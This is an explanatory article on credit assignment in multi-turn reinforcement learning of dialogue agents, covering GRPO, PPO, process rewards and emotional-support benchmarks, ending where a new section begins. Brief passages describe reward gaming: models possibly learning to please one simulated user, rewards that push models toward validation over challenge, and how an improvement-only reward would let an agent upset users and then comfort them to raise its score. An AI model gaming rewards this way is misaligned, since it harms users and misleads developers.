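# Credit assignment in multi-turn reinforcement learning of language-model dialogue agents

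## What does it mean to give one reply credit for how a conversation ends?

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, something scores the result, and the training algorithm makes well-scored actions more likely. Developers of dialogue agents use it to improve whole conversations, for instance in emotional support, customer service or shopping. The agent is a language model, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Often the only score arrives at the end, after many replies and thousands of tokens. The credit assignment problem is working out how much each earlier action contributed to that late result.

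Marvin Minsky raised the problem in 1961, asking how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions that went into it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) traces the later literature back to his wording. Dialogue is an awkward case because a reply's benefit may appear much later. A counsellor's question in the second minute can be the reason a conversation ends well in the thirtieth, even if it had no visible effect at the time or made the caller cry. An algorithm that scores each reply by its immediate effect will train the agent not to ask such questions. Scoring every reply by how the conversation ends does reward the question, but it also rewards the filler around it.

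### The training loop

During training, the model talks with a simulated user, which is usually a second language model given a written character and a problem, but sometimes a plain script. A *reply* is one complete message from the model, a *turn* is a reply plus the user's response to it, and a *rollout*, or trajectory, is one complete conversation with the current model. The simulator, or a separate language model acting as *judge*, scores what happened. Nobody supplies correct replies, so the algorithm uses these scores to adjust the model's parameters, making some of its replies more probable and others less. The next round of conversations starts from the new parameters.

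Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind in *EIBench*, with 2,009 training scenarios. After each reply, the simulator writes the user's next message and updates two scores between 0 and 100, one for how upset the user is and one for how willing the user is to trust and engage. It also decides whether the conversation ends there, with a limit of eight turns in training.

An *outcome reward* is a single score for the finished conversation. Zhu and colleagues compute theirs by placing the user's final state on a scale that they fix beforehand for each scenario, with the starting state at 0, a realistic good ending at +1 and a clear breakdown at −1. A *process reward* is a score for an individual turn. To compute it, they add half the drop in upset to half the rise in trust and divide the sum by 100. If upset falls by 10 points and trust rises by 4 after a reply, that reply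 earns 0.07. The simulator has to track these numbers anyway, so the process reward needs no extra judge.

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models to play the user and to judge each reply on three dimensions of empathy. The judge's scores move a point that represents the user's unmet needs, and the process reward is how much closer the point gets to zero need.

Any fault in the simulated user becomes part of what the agent learns. Zhu and colleagues tried two simulators and found that each favoured its own underlying model. With those models excluded, the two simulators' rankings of chatbots agreed closely (rank correlation 0.93), and the main simulator's ranking correlated at 0.82 with human annotators' preferences. This is decent evidence that simulators can tell better agents from worse ones overall, but credit assignment also requires the simulated user to react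 plausibly at each turn.

There is some reason to worry on that finer scale. *EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic crisis conversations with real ones from Crisis Text Line, a non-profit whose trained volunteers answer people by text message. The synthetic texters stayed in a negative emotion from one message to the next more often than the real ones (89.4% against 84.1%) and moved straight from negative to positive less often (10.3% against 14.9%). They come from the same kind of model that plays the user in training, though nobody had trained an agent on them.

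### Replies whose benefit comes late

An *exploratory reply* is a question or probe that is useful because of what it lets the agent do in later replies. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, study one of the simplest cases. A customer asks "What size is that jacket?" when two jackets fit the description. The agent asks which brand the customer means, and the customer's answer lets it identify the right jacket.

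In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's task, each question earns a reward of −0.1, a correct final identification earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and a script answers every valid question truthfully. An agent that guesses between two jackets is right half the time and averages 0. An agent that first asks a question that distinguishes them finishes with 0.9, but the question itself still earns −0.1, and its benefit appears only in the reward for the final identification. Drawing on earlier work, Khebour and Krishnaswamy suggest that this may be why language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do, because a label on a single reply cannot credit a question for what its answer makes possible.

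Asking a question can also lower the reward. If only one jacket fits, the agent is certain to get 1 by answering at once, but gets 0.9 if it asks first. In about two thirds of the real training episodes (7,405 of 11,082), the agent should answer at once. A method that only taught it to ask more would fail this task by making it ask unnecessary questions.

Real support conversations show a similar delay, in which the user's mood may worsen before it improves. Gong and colleagues analysed 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations with Black texters about grief, using emotion labels assigned by a small language model to estimate distress. On average, texters' estimated distress rose slightly in the message after a question or a restatement, and fell after reassurance, suggestions or information. The researchers suggest that questions invite people to say more before things calm down. They also warn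 that this is an association, and that volunteers may, for example, ask more when a texter is already getting worse. Still, on data like these, a process reward based on distress in the next message would penalise questions, which made up 24.3% of the trained volunteers' replies.

A *challenging reply* disagrees, holds a boundary or raises a painful point, and may worsen the user's state at first. Suppose a user writes, "My sister hates me, so I'm skipping her wedding." The agent answers, "She rang you twice this week. That doesn't sound like hatred to me." The user replies, "So it's my fault now." Two replies later, the user may be talking about an old quarrel that the sisters never mentioned again, or may have stopped writing.

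Clinicians treat challenge as an ordinary part of their work. In *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models*, Cross, Titov and colleagues (2026) describe therapists as judging when a person needs support and when they need challenge, and as staying engaged if the challenge brings out shame, anger or withdrawal. They add that challenge works only where there is already enough trust, and that current language models lean towards validation. They argue from clinical experience and theory, and present their argument as a source of hypotheses. The *Manual for transference work scale*, a rating guide for therapy sessions, similarly defines challenging interventions as ones that may awaken anxiety, shame or guilt but need not be unfriendly and can leave the patient feeling recognised.

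Zhu and colleagues' simulator tests boundary-holding challenges separately, in "Defense" scenes where the user applies pressure and the agent has to stay both firm and warm. All 15 models they tested scored below zero in these scenes, meaning the simulated user ended up worse off than at the start. In the sampled dialogues, some models held the boundary rigidly, with little comfort or practical explanation, and others wrote long, polite, template-like messages that missed the user's concern. So a user being upset doesn't show that a challenge was good. The training algorithm has to distinguish challenges that hurt at first but help later from those that only hurt, even though the two can look identical right after the reply.

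### Four invented conversations

In this invented example, an agent supports a distressed user over three replies. The reward for each reply is the fall in the user's distress just after it, so a negative reward means distress went up.

| Conversation | Opening reply | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Challenge that works | −2 | +5 | +5 | 8 |
| B | Comfort | +2 | +1 | 0 | 3 |
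| C | Challenge that fails | −2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| D | Comfort | +2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Opening with a challenge is equally likely to lead to A or C, and opening with comfort is equally likely to lead to B or D. A challenge is therefore worth (8 − 1)/2 = 3.5 on average and comfort (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, so a sound method should favour the challenge.

It is easy to get this wrong. The first reward alone favours comfort by four points. Comparing one conversation with another is a lottery, because A beats both comfort conversations and C loses to both. (The example also takes the average as the goal, as standard reinforcement learning does. Someone who cared more about the user in C, who ends up worse off than before, might well prefer comfort, and would have to write that preference into the reward.)

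The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given turn to the end. In conversation A, it is 8 from the first reply, 10 from the second and 5 from the third. A *value function* gives the expected return, assuming the model keeps replying as it does now. V is the value of a dialogue state, and Q is the value of a particular reply in that state. If the model opens with a challenge half the time and with comfort the other half, Q is 3.5 for the challenge and 2.5 for comfort, so V before the opening is their average, 3.

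The *advantage* of a reply is Q minus V, or how much better the reply does than expected at that point. In this example, the advantage is +0.5 for the challenge and −0.5 for comfort. These values are exact only because the example fixes the probabilities. Real training has only a handful of sampled conversations, so every credit assignment method has to estimate the advantage, and the methods differ in how they do it.

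Many algorithms also *discount* later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k turns later by γ^k, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, treat γ as a parameter that reduces noise but adds some bias, because it gives delayed effects less weight. The benefits of a good challenge are delayed, so discounting lowers its score. With γ = 0.9, the challenge in the example still scores higher, at 2.68 against 2.45. With γ = 0.8, it scores lower, at 1.92 against 2.40. The order flips at about γ = 0.87, so the choice of γ can decide whether the model learns to challenge anyone.

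### From a score to a change in the model

The model's *policy* is the set of probabilities it gives to possible replies, given the conversation so far. Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, change the parameters after each sampled reply according to one rule:

change in parameters ∝ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the conversation so far, a is the reply, π(a | s) is the probability of that reply under the current model, and A(s, a) is its advantage. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that raises the reply's log-probability fastest. The advantage sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. Schulman and colleagues explain that this makes better-than-average actions more probable and worse-than-average actions less probable. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so its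 log-probability is a sum over tokens, and the reply's single advantage applies to every token in it.

REINFORCE, the oldest version of the method, uses the return in place of the advantage in the rule above. This works on average but is noisy. In the example, REINFORCE would make conversation D's comforting opening more likely because D's return of 2 is positive, even though the expected return was 3. To reduce the noise, we subtract a *baseline* from the return, a reference level for what was expected. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the reply being evaluated. The gradients of the log-probability average to zero over the model's own replies, so subtracting the baseline changes only the scatter of the updates and not their average.

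V is the natural baseline, and according to Schulman and colleagues the resulting advantage has nearly the lowest possible noise. But plenty of noise remains, since the same challenge returns 8 on one occasion and −1 on the next, while its true advantage is 0.5. They also note that the noise grows as the sequence of actions gets longer, because each action's effect is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it.

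*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduces PPO, which makes several updates on one batch of samples and tracks the ratio between each action's new probability and its probability when the model sampled it. In dialogue training, an action is usually a single token. Once the ratio has moved beyond a set margin (the suggested value is 20%) in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. This clipping removes the incentive to change the model drastically because of one batch. It limits the damage a bad advantage can do in one round but doesn't correct the advantage, so a model that repeatedly receives the wrong sign will still drift the wrong way, though more slowly.

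### Why conversations are hard to compare

A simple way to estimate a reply's advantage is to sample several replies in the same situation and compare how well they do. This is easy for the opening reply, since the model can answer the same first message any number of times. It doesn't work for later replies, because each reply changes what the user says next, and eight rollouts from one opening message soon become eight different conversations. The second reply may answer a user who has started to open up in one conversation and a user who has gone quiet in another. If the conversation with the more open user turns out better, its second reply may deserve none of the credit.

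In the strict causal sense, a reply's credit is the difference between what followed it and what would have followed another reply from the same point in the conversation. Measuring this exactly requires conversations that are identical up to that point, but rollouts typically diverge from the first turn, a problem that Zhang and colleagues take as the starting point of their method. Sampling several continuations from each point of each conversation would force a match, but the number of conversations then grows exponentially. Four continuations at each of eight turns would produce 4^8, or 65,536, conversations from a single scenario.

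The agent also sees only the user's text and has to guess at the distress behind it. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) argues that a method should separate three cases that all look like failure afterwards: the agent knew enough and chose badly, the agent lacked information that no available action could have supplied, or the agent rightly went looking for information and the immediate result was poor. According to Zhang, most current methods don't separate these cases and judge by results. For example, the opening of conversation C was the right choice given the odds, but a method that looks only at how the conversation went will count it as a mistake.

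Training on single replies, each graded in isolation, would avoid the comparison problem. However, according to *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), such training tends to miss actions that look poor at the time but help later, and it does not teach a model to gather information before acting. In the paper's illustration, a single-turn agent puts as much as it can into one answer to try to settle the request, while a multi-turn agent would ask a question first. The replies that single-turn training misses are again the exploratory and challenging ones, so the credit has to come from whole conversations somehow.

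There are four main families of methods for assigning this credit. The first, chiefly Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives every reply in a conversation the same credit. It samples several rollouts from one starting prompt and compares each rollout's score with the group's average. The second computes a separate advantage for each reply, using process rewards or what happened from that turn onwards, so training can make one reply more likely and another in the same conversation less likely. The third trains a value function, also known as a critic, to predict the return still to come, and uses its predictions to score a reply before the conversation has finished. The fourth consists of two-level methods such as ArCHer, which train a critic on whole replies and use its score for each reply as the reward for the tokens inside it.

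## What happens when every reply gets the whole conversation's score?

The simplest approach to credit assignment is to give every reply the whole conversation's score. If a conversation went better than others from the same start, training makes every reply in it more likely, and if it went worse, less likely. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), works this way. Its baseline is the average score of conversations from the same start, which replaces the value function that PPO needs. This leaves no second network to train, so training needs far fewer computing resources.

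### From final scores to updates

In a dialogue, one training step starts from a single opening situation. The current model holds K complete conversations from it, and each one receives an outcome reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread:

advantage of conversation i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

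*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes the procedure for clarification dialogues. One number for the whole conversation becomes the advantage of every token the agent wrote. The user's messages stay in the context, but the model doesn't learn to produce them. PPO's clipping applies as before.

If the four invented conversations form one group and each conversation's score is its total return, the mean score is 3 and the standard deviation is 3.24.

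| Conversation | Opening reply | Return | Return minus mean | Advantage of every reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Challenge that works | 8 | +5 | +1.54 |
| B | Comfort | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Challenge that fails | −1 | −4 | −1.23 |
| D | Comfort | 2 | −1 | −0.31 |

The two challenges average +0.15 and the two comforting openings −0.15, so the update correctly favours the challenge. The rise in distress right after the challenge in A does not distort the update, because the algorithm uses only the total.

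Leave-one-out baselines (often called RLOO) compare each conversation with the mean of the *others*, so A's advantage before any division is 8 − 1.33 = 6.67 instead of 5. A baseline must not depend on the reply it helps to judge. GRPO's group mean breaks this rule because it includes the conversation's own score, but the effect is harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that subtracting the group mean always gives the leave-one-out advantage times (K − 1)/K, here three quarters, and a different learning rate makes up for that. The main difference between the two methods is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. REINFORCE++, as Zhang describes it, adds a penalty to REINFORCE for each token that drifts from a reference model's probabilities. Like leave-one-out, it still gives the whole conversation one score.

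### Noise, and what the division does to it

The group above conveniently had one conversation of each kind. Suppose instead that a group contains two openings of each kind and chance decides how they turn out. There is a one-in-four chance that both challenges fail, in which case the update makes challenging less likely.

Larger groups help less than one might expect, because a challenge's two outcomes lie nine points apart while its average lead over comfort is one point. With four openings of each kind, the update points the wrong way whenever three or four of the challenges fail. This happens 5 times in 16, slightly more often than before, though the wrong updates are smaller on average. Reducing the chance of a wrong update to roughly 6% takes around fifty openings of each kind.

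Dividing by the spread weakens the signal further. In groups of four where both challenges succeed, a challenge scores 2.75 points above the group mean on average, and where both fail, it scores 1.75 points below. The first gap is larger, but groups with two successes also have a wider spread, so the division shrinks their advantages more, leaving +1.00 against −0.99. The two kinds of group nearly cancel, and almost all of the remaining preference for challenges comes from groups where one challenge worked and one didn't. Over all groups with two openings of each kind, a challenge's advantage averages +0.08, compared with +0.15 if the algorithm divided every group by the same 3.24.

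The average advantage can even have the wrong sign. If challenges worked 42% of the time instead of half, they would still be the better opening, scoring 2.78 points on average against 2.5 for comforting. But their average advantage in these small groups would be −0.08, so GRPO would train the model to comfort. The distortion fades as groups grow, because each group's spread approaches the same value.

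Bay and Yearick derive the exact update for rewards of 0 or 1. If k of K rollouts succeed, the update is the average gradient of the successes minus the average gradient of the failures, all multiplied by √(k(K − k))/K. This factor is largest when half the rollouts succeed and zero when they all succeed or all fail. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight rollouts contain no success and so produce no update. On a large set of maths problems with recorded success rates, 44% of groups of eight would be all successes or all failures.

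Dialogue scores usually have more than two possible values, so exact ties are rarer, but near-ties cause a different problem. In GRPO, final emotion scores of 70, 71, 70 and 71 give the same advantages of −1 and +1 as scores of 30, 90, 30 and 90. One point of noise in the simulator's scoring can therefore produce a full-sized update.

The division can help with hard scenarios. With large groups, it makes the same gain in success rate count about 2.3 times as much in a scenario with 5% success as in one with 50%. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts and found that GRPO improved performance on the hardest ones, where Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, stalled. A developer who mainly cares about users the agent currently fails might want that weighting.

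### Poor replies in good conversations

Giving every reply the whole conversation's score credits early replies for later results, but it also credits later replies for what happened before them. Suppose that after the challenge in conversation A, the agent is equally likely to follow up on what the user has just admitted or to change the subject. Following up leads to a final return of 9, and changing the subject leads to 7. The group mean is 3, so the two replies score +6 and +4 before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. GRPO therefore makes changing the subject more likely whenever the agent does it in such a conversation, even though its true advantage is −1, because the expected return at that point is 8.

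Over enough rollouts, this averages out. The probabilities of the two replies add up to one, so equal pushes on both cancel, and the two-point difference favours following up. Ignoring the division by the spread, the shared score is right on average for both early and late replies. But a model rarely reaches the same point in a conversation twice. It samples the change of subject once, gets +4 for it, and may never sample the better reply that would have offset it.

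In longer conversations, more replies receive credit or blame they don't deserve. By Zhang's simple estimate, the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of turns. With 100 turns and a reward for success or failure, Zhang puts the signal-to-noise ratio per action at roughly 100 times worse than in a single turn. Later in the same survey, Zhang qualifies this by saying that no universal multiplier based on length alone exists. The noise also depends on the baseline, on which conversations the model produces and on how the gradients of different replies correlate.

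A conversation's length doesn't by itself determine how noisy the gradient is. If the model was almost certain to write "You're welcome", the gradient for that reply is close to zero, so the reply adds hardly any noise. Ten replies that repeat one habit push the parameters in much the same direction, so their noise adds up faster than that of ten unrelated replies. The 100-fold figure is therefore a reason for caution about long tasks, but scaling it down wouldn't reliably predict the noise in an eight-turn support conversation.

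### When rollouts begin with the same words

When rollouts in a group begin with the same words, GRPO assigns credit more finely than its formula suggests. If three rollouts share an opening, the update for that opening combines their three advantages, so it depends on their average score. Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO with outcome rewards is therefore equivalent to training with a process reward, where each shared stretch of text earns the mean score of the rollouts that contain it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens equally. Where rollouts share no text, the process reward is the same as the outcome reward.

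Overlap between attempts is common in maths training. Sullivan and Koller trained a small reasoning model with groups of six attempts per problem, and all but 12 of 6,700 groups included attempts with a shared beginning. Dialogue rollouts usually diverge at the user's first answer, and Li and colleagues judge that clarification dialogues rarely meet the overlap condition. This kind of finer credit may therefore apply to the opening words of a conversation, but seldom to the fifth reply.

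Even where it applies, averaging can teach a model to avoid a good opening. Sullivan and Koller built a toy task in which a small language model makes four left-or-right choices. One path earns +1, the seven other paths that share its first step earn −1, and the remaining eight earn +0.7. Models trained with GRPO found the best path early on but never took it in the last 50 training steps of any of the five runs. Its first step looked bad because most paths that began with it earned −1. With a milder penalty of −0.5, the models took the best path 40% of the time.

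When the researchers divided the weight of each shared stretch by the number of rollouts sharing it, the models took the best path 75% of the time in the harsher version and 57% in the milder one. A clarifying question can have the same problem as that first step. It helps only if the agent can use the answer, and early in training it often can't. The question is then penalized for the low average score of its rollouts, although the replies after it are at fault.

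### Emotional support trained on the final mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to give emotional support, rewarding it for how a simulated user felt at the end of the conversation. The simulated user comes from SAGE, a framework for testing empathy, and has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how the reply made the user feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message. The conversation ends when the user reaches their emotional goal, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns.

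The reward for the whole dialogue is the final score divided by 100. One passage of the paper also describes the running score as a reward for each turn, but only the final score appears in the experimental set-up. The researchers compared PPO with GRPO, and trained each with and without an instruction to write private reasoning before every reply. The table gives the average final emotion score in tests.

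| Training method | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 61.7 | 79.2 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 72.0 |

Before training, the model scored 13.3, and 76% of its conversations ended with an emotion score below 10. After training, between 9% and 23% did. A single score at the end of each conversation was evidently enough to teach the model a great deal, at least over ten turns. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning to please that particular simulator.

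The comparison between PPO and GRPO is less clear, and the results don't settle which assigns credit better. PPO subtracts a value function's prediction where GRPO subtracts the group mean, so PPO's advantage can change during a conversation. Wang and colleagues conclude that GRPO is steadier and that PPO can reach higher scores. PPO without reasoning did collapse during training. But the table gives only one score per setting and doesn't show how much scores vary across repeated runs. Elsewhere, the paper reports 77.7 for GRPO with reasoning instead of the table's 72.0, which would cut PPO's lead from 7.2 points to 1.5. On 30 test conversations that the researchers followed throughout training, GRPO with reasoning reached the highest score, 83.8.

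Wang and colleagues also ran PPO with a more reserved simulated user, who accepted 33% of the agent's strategies instead of 52%. The model with reasoning reached 66.4 instead of 79.2, and the model without reasoning reached 19.8 instead of 61.7. Both did worse than the models trained with the original user, even when tested on the reserved user. They suggest that a reserved user gives too little feedback for a weak model to find out what works. GRPO would probably have similar trouble, since there is little to compare within a group when every conversation ends badly.

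The models learned to praise users and express deeper empathy much more often, but they still rarely gave advice or analyzed the problem. The researchers' list of strategies has no category for disagreeing with the user or holding a boundary, so it can't show whether the models challenged users more or less often. There is reason to suspect they did so less often. The model is prompted in training to improve its friend's mood, and in 66 of the 500 training scenarios the user wants to hear that they are not at fault. If such a user is challenged and leaves unhappy, the reward itself penalizes the challenge, and no method of credit assignment can fix that.

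### Other tasks with simulated users

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the way credit is divided among turns matters. Tasks in their eight environments include booking travel around preferences the user hasn't stated, guessing what the user is thinking of, and persuading someone who disagrees. Most of the rewards are given as the agent makes progress on the task. The researchers kept GRPO's group comparison but separately varied how they turned these rewards into a score for the conversation and how they distributed reward among its turns.

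Researchers tried scoring the conversation with a plain sum of rewards and with a discounted sum that favours early progress. They also tried giving every turn an equal reward (as in ordinary GRPO), its own reward, the discounted sum of rewards from that turn onwards, or a rescaled reward that keeps small gains from disappearing. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, how the conversation was scored mattered more consistently than how the reward was distributed among turns. Using each turn's own reward unchanged often left too little signal, and training quickly collapsed.

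This is some support for sharing one score, but it comes from tasks where a useful reply often shows its value soon. None of the eight tasks involves supporting someone through distress that gets worse before it gets better. On a task like that, a discounted conversation score could give too little credit to replies that help later, as heavy discounting does to the challenge in the invented example.

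*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses the multi-turn GRPO of Qian and colleagues but focuses on the simulated user. It finds that ordinary chatbots are too cooperative when they play the user. On τ-bench, a set of tasks that combine conversation with tool use, the same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and 82% to 84% of the time with leading chatbots as users. The researchers trained a user model on human conversations and on awkward habits such as changing the requirements halfway through, then froze it and trained agents against it.

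Agents trained this way averaged 29.54 points across nine other simulated users, compared with 26.10 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. Both groups had the same training objective, so a better simulated user raised the score with no change in how credit was assigned.

Phan and colleagues then added a finer signal. After each conversation, a coaching model reads the simulated user's private thoughts about a reply and the user's next message, and writes a short note on how the agent could have done better. A copy of the agent is given the note and recomputes the probability of each token in the original reply. Training most strongly reinforces the tokens that the note makes more probable. The average rose to 31.09. But the note draws only on the user's immediate reaction, so credit for a question that helps five turns later still has to come from the task reward.

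## How can each reply get a score of its own?

To credit replies in the same conversation differently, a method needs a process reward, which gives information about individual turns, and a way to turn that reward into an advantage by comparing it with the reward expected at that point. Either step can go wrong on its own. The judge may rate each turn accurately while the algorithm compares a reply to a despairing user with a reply to a cheerful one, or the comparison may be fair while the judge rates the wrong thing.

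### From a tracked state to a reward

The two methods with the most evidence from emotional support, MICA and CTC-GRPO, both reward the change in a tracked user state. CTC-GRPO is the training method that Zhu and colleagues built on their EIBench simulator, and its process reward combines the fall in upset with the rise in trust. In MICA, the judge moves a point (x, y, z) whose coordinates stand for three needs: to be understood, to be comforted and to be encouraged to act. Zhang and colleagues reward each reply for shortening the straight-line distance from that point to the origin, where every need is met:

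φ(x, y, z) = √(x² + y² + z²)

r_t = φ_(t−1) − φ_t

For example, an invented user who starts at (−6, −8, 0) needs understanding, needs comfort even more, and needs no encouragement to act. The user's distance from the origin is 10. A reply that adds two points of comfort reduces the distance to 8.49, for a reward of 1.51. Two points of understanding earn 1.06. Two points of encouragement earn −0.20, because they push the user past zero on a dimension where nothing was missing. The reward therefore depends on what the user needs at that moment as well as on how much empathy the reply contains.

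Rewards of this kind add up to the total change, because the distance after one reply is also the distance before the next:

(φ_0 − φ_1) + (φ_1 − φ_2) + … + (φ_(T−1) − φ_T) = φ_0 − φ_T

If the reward counts setbacks as well as improvements, an agent can't raise its total by upsetting a user and then comforting them, because the gain only cancels the earlier loss. If the reward counted only improvements, the agent would raise its total each time it repeated this cycle.

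The idea comes from *potential-based reward shaping*, which adds a bonus to an existing reward for reaching better-rated states. The bonus is γ times the new state's rating, minus the old state's rating. These bonuses cancel in the same way, so they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best, as long as every final state has the same rating. That guarantee doesn't cover MICA, because MICA uses the change in state as the entire reward and leaves γ out of the formula. With Zhang and colleagues' discount of 0.95 per turn, ten units of progress are worth 10 now but about 6 if they come ten turns later. Two conversations that end in the same place can therefore have different returns.

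In EIBench, the process rewards add up to the change in the user's upset and trust scores, but the outcome reward puts that change on a different scale. Suppose a scenario starts with upset at 80 and trust at 15, and defines success as upset at 30 and trust at 50, and breakdown as upset at 100 and trust at 0. The process rewards total 0.425 for success and −0.175 for breakdown, while the outcome rewards are +1 and −1. On the process rewards alone, a breakdown would look like a minor setback, which is a good reason to keep the outcome reward too.

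How close a user is to having their needs met after a reply depends mostly on earlier replies, so this level is a poor score for the reply itself, even though rewarding it may seem simpler. On a scale of unmet need, a good reply that moves a user from 10 to 8 would score worse than a clumsy one that moves a user from 2 to 3.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, with each kind of reward. When they compared each turn with all other turns from the same scenario, rewarding the level raised the model's score on EMPA, a benchmark of long support conversations, from 13.3 to 18.2, while rewarding the change raised it to 38.5. When they compared only turns at the same position in the conversation, the gap was much smaller, with 31.5 for the level and 34.0 for the change. This fits the explanation, because replies at the same position have equally many replies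 before them, so the comparison removes part of the effect of history.

A tracked state is only as informative as the scores used to update it. Zhang and colleagues print one twelve-turn conversation with a MICA-trained model, in which a user celebrates having learned to parallel park. The judge gave eleven of the twelve replies the same score, one point on each dimension. Any difference in reward among those eleven therefore comes from the user's tracked state at the time, not from the judge's assessment of the reply. Replies in a happy conversation may differ little in quality, and one sample doesn't show how often this happens. But with scores this uniform, even a perfect way of computing advantages could extract almost no information about which replies were better.

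### Why the final score alone is not enough

Per-turn returns don't give finer credit without a process reward. Suppose the only reward is a score R at the end of the conversation. Without a discount, the return from every turn is R. If all the conversations in a group have the same length, comparing their returns at each turn means comparing the same scores every time, so every reply gets the same advantage that GRPO would have given it.

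Discounting alone doesn't change this, because it multiplies all the returns at a given turn by the same factor, which cancels when the algorithm divides by their spread. Unequal conversation lengths do change the normalized returns, because fewer conversations are still running at later turns and, with a discount, a good score counts for more in a shorter conversation. But neither effect indicates which reply helped.

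In *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) train a simulated customer for financial sales calls, rather than the agent, and reward each of the customer's messages. A conversation's score is the mean of its message rewards. The advantage of a message is its own reward minus the group's average conversation score, divided by the spread of the conversation scores. The average advantage within a conversation equals the advantage GRPO would have assigned to the whole conversation. If the judge gives only one score per conversation, every message receives that score and the formula reduces to ordinary GRPO.

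The extra information needed to score each reply separately must come from a process reward, a critic, or more conversations sampled from the same point. For tool-using agents, *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the shared score with a discounted return from each turn and adds rewards at individual turns so that those returns can differ.

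### Comparing replies to the same situation

Once each turn has a reward, comparing the rewards of several replies to the same situation is still the cleanest way to tell whether one is high or low for that situation.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, do this for search agents with a method called MT-GRPO. At each turn before the last, the algorithm samples a group of actions from the same state and normalises their process rewards within that group. It does the same for the final outcome rewards. In a task of K turns, the advantage at turn k blends the current turn's result with later ones:

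A_k = I_k + c·I_(k+1) + … + c^(K−1−k)·I_(K−1) + c^(K−k)·O

Here, I is a turn's normalised process reward, O is the normalised outcome reward, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In a two-turn task, where the agent searches Wikipedia and then answers, the search gets I + c·O and the answer gets O. A search with a low process reward can therefore still receive credit if the answer is right, but the answer receives no credit for a well-formed search.

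The two-turn experiment separates the benefit of the extra information from the benefit of distributing it well across turns. Wei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, with process rewards based on what happened when the agent used the search tool.

GRPO with the outcome reward alone ended at an exact-match score of 0, below the untrained base model's 0.05, and received no reward for using the tool. Merging the process and outcome rewards into one score for the whole attempt raised exact match to 0.33. MT-GRPO, which distributes the rewards by turn, reached 0.50. This further gain may come partly from the way MT-GRPO normalises the outcome reward separately, which changes how much a correct answer counts relative to the smaller rewards for tool use and formatting.

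Two turns is also the easiest case, because all the searches respond to the same question and so their situations match without extra sampling. With more turns, the algorithm needs a group of G samples at every turn but the last, so the number of conversations grows exponentially, to G^(K−1) for K turns. Every conversation in a group must also have the same number of turns, which suits a fixed search task better than a support conversation that a user can leave. *Turn-PPO* (2025) adds that methods of this type often need hand-tuned weights on turn-level credit, and proposes a critic instead.

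*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that gets matched situations without extra sampling. GiGPO runs eight complete attempts at one task, then finds states that occur more than once. For each repeated state, it compares the discounted returns of the actions the agent took there. It adds the result to the advantage that GRPO gives the whole attempt.

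The GiGPO paper gives an example from a simulated online shop. In one attempt, an agent opens the wrong item from a page of search results, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. In another, the agent clicks through to the next page and fails. All three actions started from the same results page, so GiGPO can rank them. Opening the right item comes first, opening the wrong item second because success came later, and clicking to the next page last.

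GiGPO worked well on two tasks that involve acting in an environment rather than talking to a person. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the success rate from GRPO's 72.8% to 86.7% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and from 56.8% to 65.0% in the online shop. The extra computation added about half a second to each six-minute training step. But more than 65% of the states in ALFWorld recurred, partly because agents went in loops or attempted impossible actions.

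Open dialogue has no equivalent of returning to the results page, because rollouts usually diverge at the user's first answer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that GiGPO then falls back to ordinary GRPO, because a reply that is alone in its group has no other replies to be compared with.

One proposal is to match similar states instead of identical ones, by comparing numerical representations of their text. This might help in dialogues with a narrow purpose, such as identifying a product. In emotional support, the method would have to compare much more than the latest message, because a user who says "I'm fine" may have calmed down or may have given up on the conversation.

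### Comparing replies at the same turn

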